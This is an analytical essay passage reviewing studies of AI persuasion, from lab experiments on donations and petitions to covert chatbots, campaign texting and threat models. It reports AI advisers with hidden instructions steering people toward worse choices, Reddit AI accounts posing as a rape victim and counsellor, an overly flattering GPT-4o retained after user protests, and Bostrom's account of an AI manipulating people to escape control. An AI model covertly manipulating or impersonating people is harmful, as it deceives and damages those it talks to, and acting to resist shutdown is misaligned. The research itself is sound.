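A simpler kind of test separates knowing what is in someone's mind from using that knowledge. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories with the help of language models. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model being tested has to determine whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

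Every question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50 percent.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.2% | 23.6% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.0% | 40.6% | 22.3% |

Larger models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, scored above 95 percent on awareness but at least 30 points lower on behaviour. o1-preview had the best behaviour score, at 84.1 percent. Scores far below 50 percent are more informative than scores near it, because they mean the model was consistently wrong. It was apparently predicting what Mary would do if she knew what the reader knows.

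Gu and colleagues had language models write the test's stories, along with two possible actions for each, one for a person who knows about the problem and one for a person who doesn't. Human checkers then kept only about a third of the stories. So models such as GPT-4 could sometimes write the right action when the instructions drew attention to the person's ignorance, but then fail to pick that kind of action when nothing drew attention to it.

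A successor from October 2026, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, defines the gap as accuracy on questions about mental states minus accuracy on questions that require using that knowledge. GPT-4o mini has a gap of about 62 points (93.0 − 31.5) when its two scores for using the knowledge are averaged. GPT-3.5 has a gap of only 18 points because it did badly on everything. The study reports both accuracies next to the gap because a model can have a small gap by doing well or badly on both kinds of question.

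*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning models with similar models that answer more directly, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and found that the reasoning models generally did no better on theory-of-mind tasks. Longer reasoning tended to go with worse answers, and limiting its length improved them. But the more direct models improved when the researchers had them work through the problem in steps.

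In SimpleToM, models readily work out what Mary knows but fail to use it. In MindGames, o3 used the listener's knowledge and wishes very well once it could see them, but failed when it had to find them out. These findings place the difficulty at different steps, but they are compatible if models use facts about a mind mainly when something puts those facts in front of them. A direct question about Mary does that, and so does a panel listing what the listener wants. Otherwise, the model has to notice for itself that the other person's point of view matters. The *Levers* study found something similar with strategies, which models could follow when told to but did not reliably choose.

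### Carlsmith's warning

An AI may not need to understand people deeply to persuade them, even though skilled human persuaders seem to work that way. Carlsmith argues that claims that AI systems will need some ability because humans use it for the same task have a poor track record. Writing complex code or playing the strategy game StarCraft might have seemed to require high-level planning, yet it was unclear whether the systems that did these things planned in that way. Self-driving cars also managed with much less understanding of what was going on around them than one might have expected.

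MindGames gives the warning some experimental support. A model can fail a test of planning theory of mind and still persuade people, so failing the test is no reason to think the model is harmless. Success at persuasion also doesn't prove that a model can work out what people want when they have reasons not to say.

Carlsmith also points out that a group of systems can plan even if none of its members does. In his example, one system proposes business plans, another predicts their effect on a company's earnings, and a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical. The persuading model and the reward model in the *Levers* study worked in the same way. Together they could choose words by their likely effect on a particular person.

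## From changed opinions to actions, and how long they last

A higher rating on an agreement scale does little for a campaign or charity unless people then vote, sign a petition or donate, and many people who agree never do. A new opinion may also fade before they can act on it. Researchers have tested for both problems by giving people a chance to act after they talk to an AI and by questioning them again months later.

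### Raising money for Save the Children

In the last of their four experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a British fundraising firm. To suit the canvassers, they chose Save the Children as the charity. The firm's team had raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, or about £36.50 per donor. Each participant had a typed conversation, typically ten minutes long, and then decided how much of a £1 study bonus to give to the charity.

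Compared with the usual neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 percent of the £1 bonus and the AI raised it by 21.3 percent, or about 15p more per listener. The often repeated claim that AI was nearly three times as effective comes from the June 2026 version of the paper, which reported gains of 6.4 and 17.2 percent. By the revised figures, the AI was slightly more than three times as effective.

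An obvious objection is that little was at stake, since listeners were giving a well-known charity at most £1, which the researchers had just handed them. Hackenburg and colleagues call the donation low-stakes and say that the result may differ for votes or for large or recurring gifts. The objection does not undermine the comparison for donations this small, since the canvassers were asking for the same amounts. But much of a canvasser's skill may lie in getting people past their reluctance to give a larger sum of their own money, and this experiment gave canvassers little chance to use that skill.

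Listeners also rated the AI above the canvassers on seven ways of moving people to act, such as arousing emotion or helping them plan how to follow through. The researchers had told it to use only one of the seven. It may have used the others unprompted, or people it had persuaded may have rated it generously on everything.

### Signing petitions

The donation experiment shows who was better at getting people to give, but not whether the conversations that change opinions most are also the ones that lead to action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had studied that question in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. In each, an AI that did not reveal its aim tried to persuade people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition, voting reform and the treatment of mother pigs.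 The researchers counted only people who finished signing on a separate website, which required them to enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

Talking to the AI for about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

How much a version of the AI changed support for the petition did not significantly predict its effect on signing in either experiment. If changed opinions were what led people to sign, the versions that changed opinions most should have collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment, which combined five models with three kinds of instruction, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second.

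That result does not show that opinion and action are unrelated, because eight or 15 points are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. For a correlation of 0.18 across eight points, the usual formula gives a range of about −0.6 to 0.8 for the true value.

One instruction was to supply facts and evidence about the issue, which had been the most effective instruction in the *Levers* study of opinions. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but it was no better at producing signatures (12 points, compared with 13). In the second, it was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for signing, at 16.2 points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would sign produced 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments produced 20.6. The best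 result, 23.7 points, came from describing all the strategies to the model and letting it choose.

People's reports of how much they had learned show the same split. Across the versions of the AI, reported learning was strongly correlated with the change in support (0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments) but not with the change in signing (−0.15 and −0.16). The information-heavy conversations still moved people to act. In the second experiment, their effect on signing was about four points smaller than that of the other strategies, a modest disadvantage on an effect of 16 points.

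The AI's effects on opinion and action may have differed because they occurred in different people. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that the effect on opinions was concentrated among people who had not already supported the petition, while the effect on signing was concentrated among those who had. If half of a group supports a petition at the start, a conversation that gets 30 percent of those supporters to sign, and has no effect on anyone else, adds 15 points to the signing rate without changing anyone's opinion. Another conversation might move all the opponents from "disagree" to "unsure", which would shift the average rating substantially but produce no signatures.

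Political scientists call getting existing supporters to act "mobilization." An AI that mobilizes people can change what they do without first changing their minds, a step that the argument from persuasion to power assumed. A study that measures only opinions will miss this influence.

### How the two results fit together

The AI's lead over canvassers was larger when the aim was action than when it was changing opinions. It raised more than three times as much extra money as canvassers did, but moved opinions a little less than twice as far when canvassers from the same firm argued about policy. This is surprising because the AI's lead over human experts on opinions seems to come from the number of claims it makes, and supplying facts about the issue was the least effective way to get signatures.

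Part of the answer may be that, in the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues told Claude to explain what an individual donation achieves, one of the eight strategies from the petition study. Knowing what £1 buys gives people a reason to give £1, whereas statistics on child hunger give them a reason to care about the problem. The AI may therefore have won by providing information again, this time about the act of donating. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the researchers neither compared different instructions nor slowed the AI to human speed, as they had in the study with debaters.

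The two results are compatible, but the donation result is not evidence that a lead on opinions turns into a lead on actions. The researchers gave the AI a different instruction for each task and chose both based on earlier experiments with thousands of people. An AI working alone would have to find the right approach itself. The petition study gives some reason to think it could, since models that were free to choose among strategies did best, though they beat the best single strategy by only 2.5 points. In the earlier *Levers* study, free choice did worse than the information instruction.

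Persuading people to take one action for a cause also had less effect on whether they took another. In the first petition experiment, the AI argued for signing a petition, and people were then asked to donate part of their bonus to the organisation behind it. The AI raised those donations by only 4.9 percent of the bonus. The later donation experiment used different charities and models, so the size of the contrast is only suggestive.

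That first experiment also gives a little evidence about stakes, because the bonus varied from £0.50 to £4. The AI raised the average donation by 8p overall and by 12p among people with a bonus of £2 or £4. If those two groups were about equal in size, 12p is around 4 percent of their average bonus. The AI's effect therefore grew roughly in proportion to the bonus, at least up to £4. Participants in both studies were deciding only about sums too small to miss.

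### Going back months later

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues invited their participants to a follow-up survey. Those who had discussed policy answered the same questions again, typically ten months after the conversation in the first two studies and five months after in the third. The table gives the persuasive effects in percentage points.

| Persuader | Right after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later | Share remaining |
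|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 15% |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 | 27% |

Most of the effect of both kinds of persuader had disappeared. About four and a half months after their conversation, people from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus and could again give any part of it to Save the Children. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much people gave. They had not preregistered the follow-up, but they analyzed it with the equations they had preregistered for the original experiments.

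In the *Levers* study, people retained between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect one month after talking to GPT-4o. If the effect shrank to 40 percent of its size each month, about 1 percent would be left after five months (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01), or roughly a tenth of a point. The other study's later follow-up found considerably more than that, which suggests that opinions slip back quickly at first and then more slowly. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues.

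Persuasion by other means fades too. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* withdrew an earlier claim that the effects of fact-checks in the 2020 US election were still detectable more than two weeks later, though they did last one week.

How much the fading matters depends on what the persuader wants. Save the Children keeps a donation even if the donor later feels no more generous than before, and a voter persuaded the day before an election needs to stay persuaded only until they vote. A movement that needs loyal members, or a government that needs continuing consent, would have to keep persuading the same people. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may talk to an AI many times, but leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

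### Conspiracy beliefs after two months

The best-known claim that AI persuasion lasts comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In the study, 2,190 Americans each discussed with GPT-4 Turbo a conspiracy theory they believed, and the model argued against it with evidence that addressed their own reasons for believing it. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the drop was just as large two months later. About one participant in four stopped believing the theory, according to MIT Sloan. Participants' intentions to act on conspiracy beliefs also shifted, though people don't always act on their intentions. All these experiments raise the suspicion that participants lower their ratings out of politeness to the researcher. The lasting drop counts against this, since politeness should wear off.

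In 2026 the journal *Science* attached an expression of concern to the article, a warning that it was checking the results. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the authors had told the journal that their description of how they screened participants did not match their analysis, and that a coding error had added spliced rows to the public dataset. They supplied a corrected analysis, which they say matches the original in direction, statistical significance and size. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

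The same three researchers have since replicated the immediate drop. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) found that belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation with GPT-5.2 about the theory and by 1.4 points after a conversation about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. They measured belief only straight after the conversation. The immediate drop is therefore well supported, but the claim that it lasts two months without fading still depends mainly on the 2024 data.

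Studies of other beliefs have found mixed results on how long the effects last. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), an AI tutor at first corrected common misconceptions better than a textbook did. Two months later its advantage had shrunk, though both still did better than a neutral conversation. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot's effect on moral judgements was at least as large two weeks after the conversation as on the same day. That experiment had only about 50 participants, and the difference from the control condition at two weeks was barely significant, so it is weak evidence that persuasion can grow with time.

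A persuasive effect can shrink because the control group changes, not only because persuaded people relapse. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalyzed an experiment by Corbett and Tangen in which an AI corrected people's misconceptions. The correction's advantage over a neutral conversation shrank from about 35 points to about 20 over two months. Belief in the misconception rose again by six points among the people the AI had corrected, but it fell by almost ten points in the neutral group, which had received no correction. The size of that fall depends partly on assumptions about the people who dropped out.

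Even allowing for this, a drop that persists in full for two months is hard to reconcile with the loss of about 60 percent in one month in the *Levers* study. The difference may come from the subject. People who learn why a piece of evidence for a conspiracy theory is wrong may seldom hear a reply, whereas people hear arguments on both sides of immigration or pensions all year. No one has tested this by following both kinds of belief in the same experiment.

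### Acting against one's own interest

An AI that sought power through persuasion would sometimes need to persuade people to act against their own interest, such as by handing over their savings or betraying an employer. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predict that AI will not be much better at this than trained people.

The donation experiment meets most of the conditions in that prediction. The canvassers were trained, the donation was a real act, and the AI did much better. But people give to charity willingly and are often glad they did. If any loss of money counts as acting against one's interest, the prediction has already failed. A more natural reading is that the person would object to the act if they understood it, and a gift to Save the Children hardly tests the prediction in that sense.

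The quiz experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* comes closer to testing whether persuasion changes actions, because quiz takers who were talked into a wrong answer had a worse chance of winning a bonus. Claude talked people into wrong answers more often than human persuaders did, but those humans were ordinary participants working for a bonus, with no training in persuasion. The quiz takers also thought they were choosing the answer that would earn them money, and it is easier to deceive people about which answer is right than to get them to knowingly accept a loss.

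People may also avoid acting on beliefs that an AI has changed, like the participants in the experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues who remained reluctant to endorse a conspiracy theory in public, perhaps because doing so could embarrass them.

A fair test of the prediction would need to include expert human persuaders and ask listeners to accept an obvious loss that they had good reason to refuse. For example, researchers could give participants a £50 bonus and have either an AI or an experienced salesperson try to persuade them to exchange it for something clearly worth less.

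## What happens outside experiments

Researchers who study persuasion pay participants to open a chat window and stay for ten minutes. A campaign or foreign government using the same models has to find its own audience, and most of the people it contacts will ignore it.

In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies this division to chatbots in elections. The effect on a population is roughly the share of people who receive the message multiplied by its average effect on them. A conversation that moves listeners by 10 points moves the population by 10 points if everyone has it, and by a tenth of a point if one person in a hundred does. Most experiments measure only the effect on listeners, because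 everyone in them receives the message.

Experiments may also overstate the persuasive effect of AI. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain pointed out that participants in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues had volunteered and knew they were talking to a chatbot in a study, and that no one measured how they voted. People who sign up to discuss politics with a machine may be unusually willing to consider its arguments.

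### Eight weeks with a hidden persuader

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions much closer to ordinary life. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an unmodified chatbot. The third had the same unmodified chatbot, followed by a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

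| Treatment | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Equivalent on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

Suppose five people rate a policy at 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80 on a 100-point scale. The average is 50, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings spread around the average, is 20. With that spread, eight weeks of covert persuasion would move the average rating by about 0.7 points, and one open conversation would move it by 7.2.

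The covert effect may be even smaller than the measured 0.034 standard deviations. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had roughly a thousand people, and a difference that small would be hard to distinguish from zero. The study therefore provides stronger evidence against a large effect than for a small one.

The most likely reason for the weak result is that the policy seldom came up. People use chatbots for tasks like fixing a spreadsheet or planning a meal, and this chatbot could argue for the policy only when the conversation turned to one particular economic question. The covert effect was about 9 percent of the open one. We would see this average if one user in eleven had a conversation as effective as the open one and the rest were unaffected, or if every user had several conversations about the policy that each had almost no effect.

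Two other differences probably widened the gap. An argument slipped into the answer to another question has to be fairly short, so it can include few facts. The open conversation also came at the end of the eight weeks, whereas any effect the covert chatbot had in the first month had time to fade. In the *Levers* study, more than half of the effect had disappeared after a month.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Their result supports this conclusion for a chatbot that has to wait for users to raise the subject. It is weaker evidence about a chatbot that raises the subject itself, or one that people consult about the subject on which it tries to persuade them.

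A shift of one percentage point could still matter if a company's chatbot talks to much of an electorate. Joe Biden won Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin in 2020 by less than a point each. But the experimental chatbot argued against whatever view each person held, so it pushed people in both directions. A developer who favoured one side could gain only by persuading users on the other side, and a one-point change in answers about a policy would not necessarily change votes by a point.

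### Advice that people ask for

AI can influence people even when its aims are hidden. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people an AI adviser for everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three worse ones. One group's adviser was neutral, a second group's had secret instructions to promote a worse option, and a third group's had the same instructions plus a set of established influence tactics it could use.

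In a study published in *PNAS* in September 2026, AI advisers with hidden aims raised the odds that people would prefer a worse option roughly five- to eightfold, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). The shift reached 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. Between 76 and 87 percent of the people who had these advisers still called them helpful, compared with 97.5 percent for the neutral adviser in financial decisions and 87.2 percent in emotional ones.

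These participants were asking the adviser about the choice it was trying to influence, and few people have a settled opinion about fitness trackers. The users in the eight-week experiment already had a view on the policy and rarely brought it up. The comparison is loose, because Sabour and colleagues still recruited their participants and the decisions were imaginary, but it suggests that a covert persuader is most effective when people ask it about something they haven't decided.

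An AI can also influence people who ask it for advice, even when no one intends it to. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 and randomly gave some of them up to five minutes with an AI assistant to discuss inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. Most people asked about their household budget, and the AI generally told them to cut back. The advice changed how their inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but it barely changed their understanding of economics or their uncertainty about inflation.

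As with the petitions, people's behaviour changed but their beliefs changed little, though here no campaign had chosen the direction. If millions of households took the same cautious advice in the same month, their combined spending could fall even though no one intended it. The advice would then have a real effect on the world without giving power to anyone in particular.

Language models seem to have little influence on people's political opinions unless they are instructed to persuade. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models instructed to argue for a side with the same models answering as they naturally would. Explicit instructions sharply increased persuasion, while the natural answers had no detectable effect. The study was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect that its researchers had decided in advance would matter. A trusted chatbot with a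 mild political slant may therefore have little effect on its users' opinions unless someone instructs it to argue for a side.

### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

In the American midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns could use the technology on voters who had not volunteered for an experiment. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a growing number of campaigns that had chatbots text voters. A campaign gives the chatbot approved material and instructions for engaging people. The chatbot can then hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in heavily Republican West Virginia, used one even though he called himself "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block data centres that local people did not want.

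Few voters wrote back. One campaign reported that 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted replied and that 10 to 20 percent of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, which cites CBS News. Other figures are of the same order:

| Who reported it | Contacted | Replied | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A midterm campaign | Not given | Not given | 1.7% |
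| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin | 1.1 million undecided voters | Over 10,000 | About 0.9% |
| Vector Political, a texting firm | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations | 0.8 to 1.2% of texts |

The Wisconsin figures come from Wisconsin Public Radio. Defend Our Courts supported Chris Taylor, a candidate for the state's supreme court, by having a "virtual assistant" text voters and invite questions about her record.

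Vector Political's figures come from NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. A partner in the firm, describing a product it sells, also told NPR that 5 to 10 percent of people respond, which is much higher than 1 percent. Both figures can be true if the firm texted the same people repeatedly. If 25,000 conversations represent 5 to 10 percent of the people contacted, the firm must have contacted 250,000 to 500,000 people and sent them five to ten texts each. The partner said that 10 to 20 percent of those who respond go on to exchange ten or more texts, which is an easier standard to meet than an hour of conversation.

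In almost all cases a person writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over only if the voter answers, a Republican strategist told NPR. The low reply rates therefore do not show that voters found the AI unconvincing, because most of them ignored the first text and never reached the AI. Americans receive many political texts, and one woman in Cleveland told NPR that she sometimes got five a day. Jessica Alter, who runs a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing, said that such texts used to work until campaigns overused them, and that AI should not be used to "rescue channels that people already hate".

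Voters who learn that a machine is writing may be even harder to engage. North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose this in the first message. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaign contacted them about an issue they cared about. It varied whether a person or a chatbot made contact and whether the aim was to persuade, and it reports one penalty for using a chatbot and another for trying to persuade. Imagined reactions are a weak guide to how people respond to a real message, and the AI in Tomaino's experiments met less resistance than a person did. But those participants had already agreed to talk, while someone who gets an unexpected text can delete it.

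### From 100,000 texts to a change in opinion

We can roughly estimate how much of the laboratory effect might survive by combining the reply rate from the midterm campaign, the 12.9-point effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured straight after a conversation, and the 1.9 points that remained months later.

| Step | If 10% of repliers stay | If 20% stay |
|---|---|---|
| Voters contacted | 100,000 | 100,000 |
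| Voters who reply (1.7%) | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| Voters who have a long conversation | 170 | 340 |
| Average shift across all 100,000, straight after | 0.022 points | 0.044 points |
| Average shift across all 100,000, months later | 0.003 points | 0.006 points |

The average shift across everyone contacted is about 0.022 (170 long conversations × an effect of 12.9 / 100,000 people). The AI is as persuasive in each conversation as in the laboratory, but its average effect is 300 to 600 times smaller because more than 99 percent of the voters never have the conversation.

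These are points on a 100-point scale of agreement, so they can't be read as votes. In the eight-week experiment, one open conversation shifted answers to a yes-or-no question by 21 percentage points. If the same shift applied to 170 to 340 people, then as a rough estimate 36 to 71 of them would change their answer on a policy question, before any fading. Fewer would vote differently as a result.

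The calculation leaves out the 1,360 to 1,530 people who replied but did not stay. Some of their shorter exchanges will have had an effect, while others will have been only requests to stop texting. Even if all 1,700 who replied had moved by the full 12.9 points, the average shift would be only 0.22 points. Who stays is a larger uncertainty. Someone who argues with a campaign's chatbot for an hour may be a committed opponent who enjoys arguing or a supporter who needed no persuading, and neither will necessarily respond like a typical volunteer in an experiment. Talking to supporters could still help the campaign if it made them more likely to vote.

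Cost per persuaded voter is a better measure of AI's advantage than average effect, because a campaign might accept a tiny effect if each text cost almost nothing. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reports an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with an AI, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, once the price of reaching people is included. A campaign with $1 million would therefore persuade 10,000 people by traditional methods and about 13,000 to 21,000 with an AI. The saving is useful but modest, because AI makes the conversation nearly free but the campaign still has to pay to reach people.

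### Covert accounts on social media

A government or firm can try to influence strangers without asking for their attention by posing as an ordinary user of a site where they already read and argue. AI companies have reported on such operations since 2024, when OpenAI described five that had used its models. They came from Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company. None scored above 2 on the six-level Breakout Scale, which OpenAI used to rate their reach. The scale runs from posts that stay within one community on one platform, through spread to other platforms and then the news media, to a policy response or a call to violence. Tadepalli notes that many of the operations used AI to write replies to their own posts, apparently because no one else was replying.

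More recently, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing against export controls and for letting Nvidia sell chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that a slogan from an unknown account changed anyone's mind, which is a reasonable guess, but no one has measured the effect.

OpenAI's first report is also weaker evidence than it seems. It describes operations from 2024 or earlier, which used models far less persuasive than today's. OpenAI can report only the operations it detects on its own service, and clumsy ones are the easiest to catch. It would have no record of an operation that ran a downloaded model on its own computers. The failed operations show that access to a language model does not guarantee an audience, but we cannot infer from them how many better operations went unnoticed.

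Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich covertly ran AI-controlled accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, for months without being noticed. Users there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI’s quiet power to persuade* (Gülen, 2025) reported at the time that the AI's comments did better than those of human users. The researchers' unpublished draft claimed that the AI won deltas three to six times as often as people did.

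Linch's article for the research organisation Forethought, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), puts the accounts at the 98th percentile of the forum's users. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of the same forum, the model reached only about the 78th percentile. If persuasiveness followed a bell curve, the gap would be about 1.3 standard deviations. But a contractor's rating of an argument and a delta from the person who holds the opinion are different measures, so the gap may be weak evidence about the model.

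No one on the forum had agreed to take part, and its rules forbade undisclosed AI. The AI accounts also posed as people they were not, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment after it had ended, and the moderators made it public. After an outcry, the researchers decided not to publish. Reddit later allowed the moderators to release the AI's comments. *How Far Did They Go?* analyses how the accounts in that archive used false identities, claimed authority and aligned themselves with the people they addressed.

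The result comes from real arguments in which no one was paid, and Linch is right that the deception makes it more realistic, since anyone using AI for illegitimate persuasion would probably lie too. But it is limited evidence of skill. The draft never went through review, the AI was compared with ordinary commenters who put in varying amounts of effort, and a fabricated personal history may have persuaded people whom the argument alone would not. Most importantly, users come to r/ChangeMyView to have their views challenged, so a persuader there does not have to compete for attention, as it would on most of the internet.

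### Users who campaigned to keep a model

Some of the clearest influence outside experiments came from GPT-4o, which no one had asked to persuade anybody. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some describing the loss of a friend or companion, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite renewed protests, saying that only about 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day.

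The users' campaign changed a company's decision about whether to keep a model running, and none of the midterm chatbots is known to have achieved as much. Unlike the participants in the experiments, these users had talked to the model by choice for months. OpenAI had partly trained its models on human approval, and in April 2025 it had withdrawn one version of GPT-4o for being too flattering. Training on approval may have produced the users' attachment as a side effect.

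It is less clear that GPT-4o influenced anyone in the sense that matters for the argument about power. Customers can campaign for a product without being persuaded by it, as they did when Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985 and they got the old one back. People who liked GPT-4o had their own reasons to want it available. To attribute the campaign to the model, we would need evidence that its conversations led people to campaign by doing more than making it pleasant to use. The users also won only a delay of about six months.

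A system can gain defenders without planning to or seeking power. Carlsmith is concerned about a system that understands what being switched off would mean and acts on that understanding. GPT-4o showed no sign of such a plan, but it stayed available for a while because switching it off would have hurt the people who used it.

### Why so little influence is visible

Tadepalli argues that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the world. Study participants volunteer their attention, probably hold their opinions loosely, and trust the AI by default. A canvasser, by contrast, has to get people's attention before they close the door. He then uses this gap as a guide to how AI will do on other tasks that are hard to grade.

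His most striking evidence is the midterm result. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 percent of it on the Republican side. If the advertisements had worked, he argues, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

Election totals cannot isolate the effect of AI. Polls miss for many reasons, including who answers them and who turns out, and no one knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. The spending also did not test what the experiments had measured, because a video made with AI gives every viewer the same message and cannot answer an objection. Research cited in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* puts the effect of ordinary campaign advertisements on vote choice at 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. Conversations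 with chatbots were closer to the experiments, but the reach calculation puts their effect at hundredths of a point on a scale of opinion, which no poll could detect. The midterms are good evidence that AI does not swing elections by several points, but they are compatible with AI being excellent at persuading the few people who listen to it.

Linch reaches a less absolute conclusion, that current AI is probably somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion. This is compatible with the finding that AI beats professional canvassers and champion debaters, because Linch is rating a much broader ability, which includes capturing attention, building relationships and persuading large groups. A model could lead at typed argument and be mediocre at the rest. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, but grants that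 there are exceptions and that both experimenters and real users may be getting less persuasion out of the models than they could.

That reasoning has a weakness, because visible effects depend on how people use a technology as well as on how good it is. Only a minority of campaigns seem to have been texting voters with AI in mid-2026. One vendor, Convos, had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was about halfway to its target of 100 for 2026 when NPR spoke to it. Several firms said their clients did not want to be named. We would expect even a skilled AI persuader to have little influence when few campaigns have used it and few voters have answered it.

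Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them, which he calls the "easy" part. The reply rates and the cost estimates both support this. He expects such bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future. This prediction is safer for campaigns that contact strangers than for the chatbots people consult every day, because those chatbots already have their users' attention.

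Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes political campaigns' efforts to shape what chatbots tell voters. Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that recruits candidates, built a tool called CampSight to monitor chatbots' answers. Its chief technology officer, Jordan Haines, says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over those answers, though he has an interest in promoting the tool. Haines told WTOP in *how ai is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) that voters used to ask canvassers about something they had seen on social media, and now ask whether what ChatGPT said about the candidate is true.

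A voter who asks that question has received the message but not yet accepted it. The uninstructed models that failed to change political opinions were discussing issues on which people usually have a view. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unknown local council candidate may have no view, which makes the answer more like advice on a fitness tracker than an argument about taxes. No one has yet measured how many votes such answers change.

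## Whether the result carries over to bargaining, strategy, business and coercion

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom listed six abilities that would help an AI take control of the world, and called them superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises what each would be for:

| Ability | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
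| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, steering what people do |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control |
| Technology research | Building weapons, surveillance systems and space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for the rest |

Bostrom counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded what the rest of civilisation could do combined, and beating 19 canvassers in a chat window falls far short of that. But he also thought an AI could use one strong ability to develop others. For example, an AI that was very good at AI research could improve its own social skills. The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that greater intelligence would bring a matching gain in power. Bostrom had pointed to the small increase in brain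 size that made humans dominant, and Davis replied that a much larger increase earlier in evolution had no such effect.

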